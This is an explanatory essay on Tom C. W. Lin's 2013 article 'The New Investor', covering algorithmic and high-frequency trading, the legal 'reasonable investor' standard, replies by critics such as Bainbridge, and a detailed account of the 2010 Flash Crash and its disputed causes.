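# Tom C. W. Lin's "The New Investor" and the idea of cyborg finance

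## The article, the markets it described and the investor in the law

*The New Investor*, by Tom C. W. Lin, is a law review article about what happens to securities regulation when computers do much of the investing. The *UCLA Law Review* published it in 2013 (volume 60, page 678), while Lin was an assistant professor at the University of Florida. Lin uses "cyborg finance", or "cy-fi", to mean a financial industry whose main players are part human and part machine. By the spring of 2014 Lin had moved to Temple University in Philadelphia and written a companion article, *The New Financial Industry*, for the *Alabama Law Review*. Lin attached both articles to *Comments on the Cybersecurity Roundtable* (2014), a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets.

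The argument has five parts. Lin opens with the spread of computers through ordinary life and then through finance. In the second part, he discusses the investor whom lawmakers and judges have in mind, and proposes that a "new investor", a person aided by machines, is emerging beside two older models. The third part covers attacks on the computers of financial firms and sudden crashes like the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. In the fourth, Lin describes two risks to the financial system as a whole, one arising from speed and the other from connection. He adds that law lags behind finance, and that regulators and smaller firms lack the resources of the biggest traders. In the last part, he argues that models cannot control randomness, so finance needs human judgment alongside machines, much as law needs flexible standards alongside fixed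 rules. He concedes early in the article that any such account will be incomplete and will become outdated.

### Trading by formula

Cyborg finance extends, in Lin's view, throughout the industry, but it is most prominent in stock markets, and most of his examples come from there. He groups them under the term "black box trading", which means trading in which computers running mathematical formulas make the decisions. The term can mislead readers used to hearing modern AI described as a black box. Lin means that outsiders cannot see how the formula works, though its owner may understand it fully.

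Black box trading takes two main forms, which overlap. Algorithmic trading is buying, selling and holding according to preset formulas, often with no human involvement once someone has installed the program. High-frequency trading uses computers to place very large numbers of orders within seconds or thousandths of a second. The first term describes how a firm reaches a decision, and the second describes the pace of its trading. A pension fund whose program splits one big purchase into small pieces over an afternoon is trading algorithmically but not at high frequency.

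Much of this activity had left the traditional exchanges by the time Lin wrote. A dark pool is a private venue that hides orders from the wider market. Large institutions like dark pools because other traders who see that a fund wants to sell a million shares will sell first, and the price will fall before the fund is done. Lin links dark pools to the growth of "shadow banking", which is a stretch because that term normally refers to lending outside the regular banks, and dark pools do not lend.

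Computers also did work other than trading. BlackRock, then the world's largest asset manager, used its Aladdin system to help clients allocate capital and measure risk. Lin reports that BlackRock also used it in 2008 to help the US Treasury with the rescues of Bear Stearns, AIG, Citigroup, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

### How rules and machines drove each other

Regulation mattered as well as engineering. In the companion article, Lin describes a loop in which new technology encouraged regulators to reform the rules, and the reforms spurred more technology. His account relies mainly on three SEC measures.

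Until 2001, US stock markets quoted prices in fractions of a dollar. The switch to decimal prices, completed by April of that year, cut the smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to a cent. Dealers who made their money from the gap between buying and selling prices then earned less per share, which favoured firms that could trade very large volumes at almost no cost per trade.

In 1998, the SEC adopted Regulation ATS, short for "alternative trading systems". It widened the SEC's reading of "exchange" to include a broad range of electronic trading systems and gave them a settled legal way to operate. Among them were electronic communication networks, which match buy and sell orders by computer. These networks gave firms direct access to the market, without going through a salesperson or dealer.

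Regulation NMS ("national market system") followed in 2005. It was meant to link the scattered electronic venues into one market and increase competition among them. Its best-known rule requires trading venues to guard against filling an order at a worse price than another venue is openly displaying. The rule was partly consumer protection, but once the best price for a share could appear on any of several venues, a firm that could watch them all and react first had an advantage worth paying for.

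Lin's evidence for the loop is mostly the order of events, in which machines arrived, the rules changed, and more machines arrived. His own figures suggest that the American rules cannot fully explain the growth in machine trading. High-frequency trading also grew in the foreign-exchange market, which Regulation NMS does not govern, from about 13 percent of flows in 2004 to 30 percent in 2010.

The article's main figures for share trading date from 2011, when high-frequency trading made up about 60 percent of the seven billion shares traded each day in the United States and about 35 to 40 percent of trading volume in European shares. Lin also cites a 2010 estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that about 400 of the 20,000 trading firms in the United States, or 2 percent, made the high-frequency trades in US equities.

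Some of the other numbers bear less weight than Lin puts on them:

- Daily volume on the New York Stock Exchange rose 164 percent between 2005 and 2010, according to Lin, who attributes the increase to high-frequency trading. The footnote points to a *New York Times* report from July 2009, which cannot have covered the end of that period, and the article offers no separate evidence for the cause.
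- In 2010 more than 60 percent of trading in stocks listed on the New York exchange took place on "separate computerized exchanges". Lin gives the figure while discussing dark pools. A computerized exchange need not be dark, though, so the number says little about how much trading was hidden.
- As a sign that black box trading pays, Lin notes that hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions) earned an average of 10.4 percent a year from mid-1993 through 2010. That is an average for hedge funds generally, whatever their methods. The record of Renaissance Technologies, a fund company that does trade by formula, is better evidence: about 35 percent a year after fees for nearly two decades from 1990. But it is one of the most successful firms in the business, and so hardly typical.

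Even with these limits, the figures support the broad picture that computers handled a very large share of the trading. They are better evidence of the scale of the change than of what caused it or who gained.

Lin uses the term "artificial intelligence" from the abstract onward, but much of what he describes under that name is preset formulas. A person worked out the rule, a programmer coded it, and a computer applied it faster than anyone could by hand. Software that could read a company's filing within seconds and send traders a summary came closer to what people now call artificial intelligence.

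In a trading system that learns from data, by contrast, nobody writes the final trading rule. The designers choose a body of past data (prices, orders, news text), a measure of success such as the error in predicting the next price, and a model with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure then changes those numbers bit by bit until the score improves, and training on newer data can change the rule. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a statistical regression, a standard tool of the older quantitative funds, also takes its numbers from data. But an analyst picks the regression's few variables and can read the resulting formula, whereas the owner of a large neural network usually has to test it to find out what it will do.

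Lin cites a June 2012 newspaper report on an early landmark in machine learning, in which 16,000 processors learned to recognise cats. He uses it in a footnote to support the claim that machines still cannot do everything people can. When he writes about intelligent machines in finance, then, it is safest to picture machines that carry out human instructions very fast.

### The reasonable investor

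US securities law depends heavily on a hypothetical "reasonable investor". A company that misstates or leaves out a fact is liable only if the fact was "material", which depends on how much it would matter to that investor. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a case about a shareholder vote.

National Industries had bought 34 percent of the voting shares of another company, TSC, and had placed five of its nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National in return for National's preferred stock and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). The two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over what the statement left out. One omission was that an investment bank that had called the terms fair had valued the warrants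 at about $3.50 each, below the $5.25 market price in the statement. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium for holders of TSC's common stock from 22 percent to 2 percent.

The appeals court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important, and so had ruled for Northway without a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter standard, requiring "a substantial likelihood" that such a shareholder would consider the fact important when deciding how to vote. The missing fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available to the investor. Northway did not have to prove that anyone would have voted differently, but the justices found none of the omissions so plainly important that a court could skip the trial. On the warrants, they noted that common shareholders still received a premium of 14 percent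 at the lower valuation, based on share prices in early October, when the companies had set the terms.

The 1976 case, which Lin presents as a ruling on securities fraud, concerned the rules on soliciting shareholders' votes. The U.S. Supreme Court extended its test to fraud in the buying and selling of shares in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer of materials for the steel industry, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then accepted a takeover at $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. The company argued that talks could not be material until the two sides had agreed on price and structure, partly because early news of them might mislead the public. The Court answered that this view "assumes that investors are nitwits". It held that whether merger talks are material depends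 on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company.

The test was still good law when Lin was writing. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), as the National Law Review reported, the Court applied it unanimously and refused to limit material facts about drug safety to statistically significant ones.

Lin observes that courts have never settled on one clear definition of the reasonable investor, and legal scholars have argued over the figure's sex, temperament and sophistication. The prevailing reading nonetheless equates the reasonable investor with the rational actor of neoclassical economics, who has stable preferences, gathers the right amount of information and makes the best possible choice. Regulators have added that this investor holds shares for the long term. Lin's source for that point is the SEC's release on Regulation NMS, in which the agency described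 the welfare of long-term investors as a core concern, although the rules also helped to build a market in which speed was very profitable.

Treating investors as rational actors leads to a policy of disclosure, on the theory that investors who have the facts can protect themselves. Lin acknowledges that this policy has worked well for decades and that, by many accounts, other developed countries envy the result.

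The two Supreme Court opinions only partly fit this reading. *Basic* supports it, since the justices credited investors with the ability to weigh a probability against a payoff. They also held, by four votes to two, that courts may presume shareholders relied on the market price, reasoning that the price reflects most public information. The 1976 opinion is evidence against it, because the justices worried that companies afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". That would not be a problem for a perfectly rational investor with unlimited attention. The Court also compared the decision to the one juries make about the "reasonable man" in negligence cases, who is not expected to be perfectly rational. So the rational actor seems to come more from how regulators and scholars have read the test than from the test itself.

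### The irrational investor

Behavioural economics, the study of how people depart from the textbook model of choice, challenged the idea of the rational actor. Real investors are overconfident and too optimistic, and they feel losses more keenly than they should. The way a choice is presented can also change their decision. Lin gathers these findings into a second model, the "irrational investor". The label overstates his view, which is that real people are imperfectly rational and, in many ways, predictable in their mistakes.

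Lin's most memorable example is Computer Literacy Inc., whose shares rose 33 percent in one day when it changed its name to fatbrain.com in 1999. He takes the figure from *Your Money and Your Brain*, a 2007 book by the financial writer Jason Zweig. The episode alone proves little, because a new name can carry real news about where a business is heading. But Zweig also claims that in 1998 and 1999 a group of companies that added ".com", ".net" or "Internet" to their names beat the rest of the technology industry by 63 percentage points, which is harder to explain that way. Lin also cites the housing boom before 2008, when buyers assumed prices would keep rising and many borrowers signed mortgages they did not understand.

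Lin concludes from this that regulators have written rules for one population and applied them to another. The behavioural evidence refutes the idea of the reasonable investor if it is meant to describe how people invest. But many courts appear to treat it as a standard of conduct, which people can fall short of without refuting it, just as careless drivers do not refute the duty to drive carefully. The evidence is a stronger objection to the policy of disclosure, which works only if real people read what companies publish and use it sensibly. Lin notes that investors often failed to read or heed the warnings in company filings during the dot-com boom.

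Lin writes that most financial regulation still exists for the rational investor, and he thinks technology is narrowing the gap between that ideal and real investors. He does not ask lawmakers to replace the rational investor with the irrational one.

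## The new investor as part human and part machine

After the rational and the irrational investor, Lin describes a third type, the new investor, whose computers make up for some human weaknesses. His title is a tribute to Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor*, a classic guide to choosing shares by their underlying value, and he writes that Graham's title character has since become a cyborg. He calls the model "aspirational" and accepts that the reasonable investor still dominates legal theory, even though machines have displaced people in much of the trading. He also urges regulators to heed the model's "realism", which is somewhat at odds with calling it aspirational, because a description of how investors behave would justify different rules from an account of how they might behave at their best.

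### The five traits

The new investor is better informed, or at least has "better access to better information". Lin points to financial news on phones and social media, and to the SEC filings of every public company, which anyone can read online. These examples support the claim about access, but they do not show that people understand the information. In *Reasonable Investor(s)*, Lin (2015) cites a 2012 SEC study which found that American investors "lack basic financial literacy".

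The new investor is also faster. Lin traces financial technology from couriers and ponies through the telephone to supercomputers, and says that the timescale of finance has shrunk from days to nanoseconds. His most striking figure, for how long investors keep a share, is almost certainly wrong, for reasons explained below.

The next trait is diversification, which means spreading money over assets that are unlikely to fall together. Besides stocks, bonds and commodities, the new investor can buy foreign currencies, options, swaps (contracts to exchange one stream of payments for another) and exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like a single share. Lin says only that this access spreads risk "in theory", and the caution is warranted. Investors can diversify by buying a cheap fund that tracks the whole market, but they can also concentrate their risk by putting their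 savings into options on one company.

Lin argues that the new investor is less emotional because behavioural research makes people aware of their biases and computers then carry out a plan without fear or greed. The claim about computers is plausible for large trading firms, but the evidence for ordinary savers is thin. Lin mentions the portfolio-checking tools of the online brokers Charles Schwab and E-Trade, and his footnote cites *Day Trading for Dummies* and an E-Trade Super Bowl commercial. He concedes that investors will continue to make mistakes, and he gives no figures on whether people who used the tools traded better.

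The new investor's fifth trait is humility, which is more clearly a hope than the other four. The humble investor knows the limits of models and keeps in mind an "antilibrary", the risk writer Nassim Taleb's term for the things one does not yet know. Lin quotes *The Financial Modelers' Manifesto* (2009) in support, in which Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, two specialists in financial mathematics, said that experience had taught them to be "very humble" about applying mathematics to markets. But two experts' warning to their own profession just after a financial crisis is poor evidence that investors in general had grown humbler.

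### From four years to 22 seconds

Lin quotes *Dark Pools* (2012), by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Scott Patterson, to show how speed had changed investing. According to the passage, the average holding period for a stock was four years at the end of the Second World War, eight months by 2000, two months by 2008 and 22 seconds by 2011. Lin's quotation ends there with an ellipsis, which replaces the words "at least according to one professor's estimate".

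*Gone In 22 Seconds*, an investigation by the New York think tank Demos that The American Prospect (2013) also published, gives the fullest account of where the number came from. The professor was Michael Hudson, an economist at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. In an interview dated 1 January 2011, Hudson said the average had "gone up from 20 seconds to 22 seconds in the last year", so even the original source described a slight lengthening. Talking Points Memo's *Econ. Professor* repeated the figure as the average time a US stock is held.

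Hudson told Demos that he first heard the number from traders, then checked it against data from the New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. He did not publish the check, which he said gave more weight to heavily traded shares. He had earlier given a different answer in an email to Al Lewis, a Dow Jones columnist, saying he had been napping and was misquoted. But the recording shows him in a studio, speaking precisely. Demos concluded that with trading this fast "slight inaccuracies do not really matter".

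An average holding time of 22 seconds is far too short to be consistent with Lin's own figures. A US trading day lasts six and a half hours, or 23,400 seconds, so a share held for an average of 22 seconds of trading would change hands more than 1,000 times a day. Americans traded about seven billion shares a day in 2011, so the entire US stock market would have had to consist of fewer than seven million shares, far fewer than a single large company usually has.

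The earlier numbers in the series are better sourced. Haldane (2011), in *The race to zero*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, had already described the fall in the average holding period from four years to eight months to two months. He presented it as another way of stating turnover, which is trading volume relative to the number of shares. If traders turn over the whole market six times a year, the average holding period is two months. Patterson's passage therefore combines three figures based on turnover with a fourth from an interview.

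Turnover is a rough guide to how long people hold shares. If a company has 100 shares, and 90 never trade during the year while the other 10 change hands 60 times each, there are 600 trades and an "average" holding period of two months, although nine-tenths of the shares have not changed hands. Studies that follow actual holdings get different results. Cremers and colleagues found that institutions' average holding period rose from 1.2 years in 1985 to 1.5 years in 2010, according to a summary by PRI, a United Nations-backed network of investors. They used quarterly reports, which miss any position that a firm opens and closes within the quarter, so their figure leaves out most high-frequency trading.

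*How long do equity owners hang on to their stocks?* (Ødegaard, 2017) covered every owner in one stock market over 15 years. The median holding lasted 0.75 years, about a million times longer than 22 seconds. Estimates based on turnover had the opposite error in that market, greatly overstating holding periods. Neither study rules out very short holdings at particular firms. Haldane put the upper limit on high-frequency traders' holding periods at around a day, so 22 seconds could well describe one of them, but it does not describe the average investor.

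### Households and high-speed firms

Ødegaard also found that private individuals held their shares longest and financial firms held theirs for the shortest time. This points to a difficulty with treating the new investor as a single figure, since few real investors, if any, have all five traits. Lin's evidence on information, diversification and self-control is partly about households with a phone and an online broker, while his evidence on speed comes from firms that pay to place their computers next to an exchange's computers.

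The two groups also trade against each other, and one group's speed can leave the other less informed. Haldane observed that being informed used to mean having a better view of a company's profits or interest rates, but among very fast computers it means seeing the market price sooner. A slower trader may not know the price at which an order will go through. Haldane also reported that the gap between buying and selling prices on UK shares had narrowed about tenfold since 2004, which saves households money in calm markets. High-speed trading may well have left households better off on balance, even though they do not trade at high speed themselves.

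In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the law professor Bill Bratton (2013) praised the article but objected to the comparison with Graham. Graham and his contemporaries distinguished investment, which they thought always good, from speculation, which could be destructive. Bratton considered algorithmic and high-frequency trading speculative, and so viewed them less favourably than Lin did. He admitted that modern financial economics had abandoned the distinction long ago.

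Bratton seems to be right about high-frequency trading. Lin describes Graham's investor in a footnote as "thoughtful, rational, and value driven", and in 2015 he wrote that high-frequency investors often trade "without any regard for the fundamentals" of the businesses involved. The objection is much weaker against slower algorithmic trading, such as a pension fund's purchase of shares it means to keep. It also does not settle who deserves legal protection. In his 2015 article, Lin quotes a federal appeals court, which held in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968) that "speculators and chartists" are reasonable investors too. That ruling also counts against the idea that the law has only ever been meant for long-term shareholders.

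### Most people are not cyborgs

In *The New Investor Cliffhanger* (2013), the most detailed reply to the article, UCLA corporate law professor Stephen Bainbridge argued that the cyborg is the wrong metaphor. He wrote that the word brings to mind Darth Vader, and he called the claim that everyone is now a cyborg "demonstrably false when applied to investing". Retail investors directly owned only 38 percent of US equities in 2009. Most ordinary people invest through pension and mutual funds and do not use the kind of trading technology that concerned Lin.

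The 38 percent figure shows who owns shares directly, which is a different question from who uses machines. Some of those direct owners traded through online brokers with the tools Lin had in mind. Many of the rest had savings in funds whose managers traded by computer, so machines were working for them at one remove. (Bainbridge's footnotes also put the share held by financial intermediaries at about 74 percent. With the 38 percent, that adds up to more than the whole market, so his two sources must differ in date or definition.)

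Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "cyborg". Lin relies partly on writers who count anyone who spends the day connected to cars, telephones and computers as a low-tech cyborg. Nearly everyone is a cyborg in that sense, which makes the category useless to a regulator. Bainbridge had in mind a closer union of person and machine, and he was right that most investors are not cyborgs in that sense.

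Bainbridge's other objection concerned juries, and he wondered how Wall Street's machines would "find a jury of their peers". In *United States v. Sayre* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to explain "reasonable investor" to the jury in a securities fraud case, because the term lay within jurors' "ordinary experience and understanding". Bainbridge asked whether jurors could still be expected to understand the term if technology was changing what a reasonable investor is and most people were not cyborgs.

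Jurors often judge matters outside their own experience with the help of expert witnesses, so unfamiliarity alone need not stop them. The harder problem is that different trading programs respond to different information. A program that trades on the flow of orders may not use company filings at all, so hardly any corporate fact would be material to it. A program that scores the wording of filings may react to a changed adjective that no person would care about. A materiality test based on either program would protect human investors poorly.

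### From the cyborg investor to the algorithmic investor

In his published reply, *Vistas of Finance*, Lin (2013) largely accepted the point about juries. He found it hard to believe that most jurors would picture a reasonable investor as an automated system trading billions of dollars in milliseconds. He proposed a separate legal category, the cyborg investor, which regulators might define by minimum levels of computing power, execution speed and financial sophistication. Most households would fall outside this category, so Lin also gave up, in effect, the claim that everyone is a cyborg for the purposes of investing.

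Lin suggested that the new category could be part of an existing one, accredited investors. The SEC allows these people and institutions to buy into private offerings with fewer protections, on the theory that they can "fend for themselves". At the time, an individual qualified with a net worth above $1 million or an annual income above $200,000. The fit is awkward because high-speed firms do most of their trading on public markets, where accredited status makes little difference.

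He also suggested that companies might disclose more information, and more kinds of it, because machines often read it. As signs that policy was already moving this way, he cited a law requiring prompt publication of swap prices, an audit trail of trades and the SEC's decision to let companies make announcements on social media. The swap rule is a fair example, but the other two are weaker, because the audit trail exists to help regulators and people read social media. Extra disclosure could also make filings harder for people to read, unless companies put the extra material in separate data files.

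By 2015 the cyborg had become the "algorithmic investor". In *Reasonable Investor(s)*, Lin argues that regulation treats investors as identical when they are not, and he sets out five types. The reasonable investor is a rational person of average wealth who buys and holds. Each of the other four departs from that picture in one respect:

- The irrational investor has ordinary human biases.
- The active investor pressures company managers or trades over short periods.
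- The sophisticated investor has unusual wealth or expertise.
- The entity investor is an organisation, such as a hedge fund or a government body.

The types overlap, so a hedge fund can be active, sophisticated and an entity at once. Lin wants policymakers to formally recognise the algorithmic investor as another type and adjust disclosure and materiality standards to suit. He acknowledges that regulators already know investors differ, and that existing categories are crude. For example, an 18-year-old who inherits a fortune counts as accredited even without knowing anything about finance.

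This typology improves on the single new investor of 2013 because it lets speed, wealth and rationality vary separately. It can also include the pension and mutual funds that Bainbridge had pointed to. But the algorithmic type differs in kind from the others, because an algorithm is a method of trading, and the same fund may use one in the morning and a human trader in the afternoon. A regulator would have to decide whether the legal status applies to the owner, the program or the particular order.

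### Companies that write for machines

Companies adapted to machine readers without waiting for a legal category. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), machine downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao and colleagues estimated each company's machine readership from these downloads and from the share of its stock held by investors equipped with AI. They found that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and toned down language that algorithms score as negative.

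Two events help to distinguish this from a general trend towards more cheerful writing. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words with negative meanings in financial documents. Only then could trading software count the words on that list and companies deliberately avoid them. Cao and colleagues linked the later fall in measured negative sentiment to machine readership, and they used the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model, as a second test. The effect was stronger at companies that needed outside financing, which had more to gain from a favourable reading, and at companies that faced less risk of lawsuits.

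Downloads are an imperfect measure, since a program may collect thousands of reports for an archive and never trade on any. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025), which covers 207,684 filings from 2018 to 2025, similarly warns that a count of machine-readable facts in a filing does not measure "realized AI use". Still, the timing around 2011 makes it hard to explain the change in wording without machine readers.

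The finding confirms Lin's 2013 claim that machines had become an important audience for disclosure. But it weakens the idea that computers make investors more rational, because a program without fear or greed can still misjudge a company that has learned which words to avoid. A rule allowing fuller disclosure for machines would give companies more text to adjust in this way.

### Trading agents for ordinary customers

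Bainbridge's statement that ordinary investors do not use high technology to trade was fair for 2013. By 2026, retail customers could have AI agents trade for them, including agents from Robinhood, a brokerage popular with small investors. A customer who gives such an agent a goal and lets it choose the trades is much closer to Lin's hybrid than someone who looks up a share price on a phone.

The agents answer only part of the objection. A broker may offer an agent, but this does not show how many customers rely on it, and people who own shares only through a pension fund have no direct use for it. An agent also does not give a household the speed of a specialist firm, which depends on expensive equipment and on being physically close to the exchange. It might trade less impulsively than the household would or interpret company filings better, but testing this would require data on customers'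 returns.

More jurors may gain personal experience of letting software invest, which would make Bainbridge's worry about juries less pressing. But if a company's filing misleads the software agent and the customer has never read it, a court would have to decide whose reading counts. The usual test assumes a single reasonable investor and was not designed for a decision split between a person and a program.

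### The defence of humans

In the last part of his 2013 article, Lin considers what is left for the person to do if software can read the filings and place the trades. Bainbridge thought this a worthy subject for philosophers but out of place in an article on market regulation. Lin starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which can be assigned probabilities, and uncertainty, which cannot. Models deal with risk. Because they rely on past data, they cope poorly with the rare, extreme events that Taleb calls black swans. Before 2008, many models did not properly account for a steep and lasting fall in American house prices, and the banks and hedge funds that trusted them suffered catastrophic losses.

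This is a good argument against blind faith in models, but a weaker argument that people are needed. People also forecast badly under uncertainty, and plenty of bankers and home buyers were just as wrong about house prices. Lin must also show that people are better than machines at noticing that a model has stopped working and at deciding what to do next. He mostly asserts this, writing that machines lack the "awareness, judgment, and sophistication of human intelligence" and that people must therefore design the experiments, invent the algorithms, check the data and interpret the results.

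That is no longer true as a general statement about ability. AI systems of 2026 write and test software, plan experiments and interpret the findings, often with little supervision. Some of Lin's examples from 2013 already suggested this, including a statistical model that had predicted Supreme Court decisions better than legal experts did. A stronger case for human oversight today would be that AI systems still make mistakes that are hard to foresee, and that the methods for checking that they pursue the goals their owners intended are imperfect.

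Lin compares machines to legal rules, which are precise but rigid, and humans to legal standards, which are flexible but uncertain, and he concludes that finance needs both. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles the answer in advance, while a standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, requires someone to weigh the circumstances. Drawing on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, he adds that standards make people deliberate, which should improve their decisions, though he also cites a 2009 study suggesting that deliberation can make choices worse. The comparison suits the preset formulas of his day, but a modern language model is flexible and uncertain like a standard, because it adjusts to context and its owner cannot fully predict what it will do.

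Lin ends by calling the choice between humans and machines a false one. He writes that the future contest is "among humans with machines", and that people will remain responsible for the results. This was plainly true of the high-speed firms of 2013, whose staff chose the strategy and wrote the code. The customer of a trading agent still chooses the agent and bears the losses, but may not have made any of the individual decisions that caused them.

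## Warnings about speed, linkage and opacity

Lin counts speed among the new investor's strengths, but it is also his main worry. He fears that a market of very fast, closely connected computers can do serious damage before anyone understands what is happening. His leading example is the Flash Crash.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, issued the official account five months later. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited version of the account's summary.

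The trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. News of Europe's debt crisis had unsettled traders all day on 6 May 2010. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average had fallen about 2.5 percent. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

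High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. They seldom hold more than a few thousand, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to cut their holdings. The fund's program tied its selling to trading volume, so it sold faster as volume rose. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. Then, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts back and forth while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 percent, to 1,056, and the waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million.

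At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

Individual shares were still falling. Many dealers' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and some dealers then withdrew, leaving almost no buyers for some shares. Sell orders for those shares went through at "stub quotes", prices far from the market price that dealers post only to meet a duty to quote. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, Accenture reached its low of one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had stopped falling. Sotheby's rose from $34 to $99,999.99. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

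Lin's order of events cannot be right. He writes that other programs began selling large blocks seconds after the fund had finished, and he puts the 3 percent fall between 2:41 and 2:44. But the fund's sale began at 2:32 and took about 20 minutes, so it ended some six minutes after the 2:45 low. The fund had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the low, and it sold the other 40,000 as the market recovered. The mistake affects the lesson, because in Lin's version one big sale sets off the next, whereas the regulators described a loop in which the fund's selling and other traders' reactions reinforced each other.

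### Disputes over the cause

In his introduction, Lin blames "automated computer programs" for the crash, but he later notes, more carefully, that regulators did not put all the blame on black box traders. Later research supports the more careful version. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade, and found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded as prices fell. Those traders and the slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The regulators had relied partly on an early version of this study, however, so it is not fully independent support for their account.

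Others doubted that the fund's sale mattered so much. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) recounts the data firm Nanex's finding that the fund made most of its sales after the market had bottomed. This finding fits the official figures. Nanex also argued that the fund's program only waited for buyers and never sold into existing bids. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had data from the fund company itself and found that half of the sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

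In the computer simulation in *Rock around the Clock* (2014), flash crashes occurred only when high-frequency traders were present. This makes it plausible that fast trading was necessary for the crash, but the result depends on how the simulated traders behave, and real ones may behave differently.

In 2015 US authorities named another possible contributor to the crash, a London futures trader called Navinder Singh Sarao. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his "spoofing", which means placing orders he did not intend to fill in order to mislead other traders, had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. The criminal complaint, which appears in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, made the similarly limited claim that Sarao had added to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, which was one cause among several. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to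 spoofing and wire fraud and admitted gains of at least $12.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. He was sentenced to a year of home detention, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

The plea establishes that Sarao cheated, but not what caused the crash. He also admitted the regulator's allegations in a proposed settlement that the CFTC (2016) announced. His admission is weak evidence about causation, since he could not have known how everyone else's programs responded to his orders. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the question with millisecond records of the E-mini order book. They found that large imbalances far from the current price, of the kind Sarao created, had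 little or no relation to later price movements. They thought it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some program had been reacting to orders like his, because outsiders cannot see how the programs worked.

### Too fast to save

Lin calls the danger of speed "too fast to save". Programs can act on false data or repeat an error thousands of times before anyone steps in, and a single trader can build a ruinous position with a few clicks. Lin takes his worst case from Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor*, in which enemies feed false data into the securities markets. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion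 in market value within minutes and regained it almost as quickly once the agency denied the story.

Lin's example of a failed safeguard is Progress Energy, a North Carolina utility. After the Flash Crash, the SEC had approved a circuit breaker that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. On 27 September 2010, Progress Energy's share price fell from $44.57 to $4.57. The breaker should have paused trading at about $40.11, after a 10 percent fall. It was triggered, but the price kept falling on Nasdaq.

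Lin seems to get both the dur­ation and the cause of the fall wrong when he writes that it took "a matter of minutes" and blames an errant algorithm. Barr (2010), in *Progress Energy joins flash crash crowd (Updated)*, quoted Nasdaq's explanation that a trading firm had entered an inaccurate limit price. Bloomberg data reposted on Daily Speculations list all 53 cancelled trades in the same second, 12:57:42 p.m. The brokerage Themis Trading wrote that the circuit breaker took about five thousandths of a second to take effect, and that dozens of trades below $40 went through in that time.

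The correct details strengthen Lin's point about speed, but they also show that the damage was mostly reversible. Nasdaq cancelled trades at $38.10 or lower, about 5 percent below the trigger price, so someone who sold at $4.57 got the shares back but someone who sold at $39 did not. However, traders told regulators after the Flash Crash that not knowing which trades would stand had made them less willing to buy. The SEC approved clearer cancellation rules that September.

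### Rogue traders and weak controls

Speed explains much less about Lin's human examples. In 2008, as he recounts, a trader at the French bank Société Générale took $69 billion in unauthorised positions, which cost the bank about $7 billion to unwind. The trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid his bets behind fictitious trades for well over a year, and staff failed to follow up more than 70 internal alerts, so the bank had time to react. Lin has the reasonable reply that banks had given up checks for the sake of speed. But a computer can add up a trader's positions as fast as the trader can build them, so the bank lacked someone willing to act on the total.

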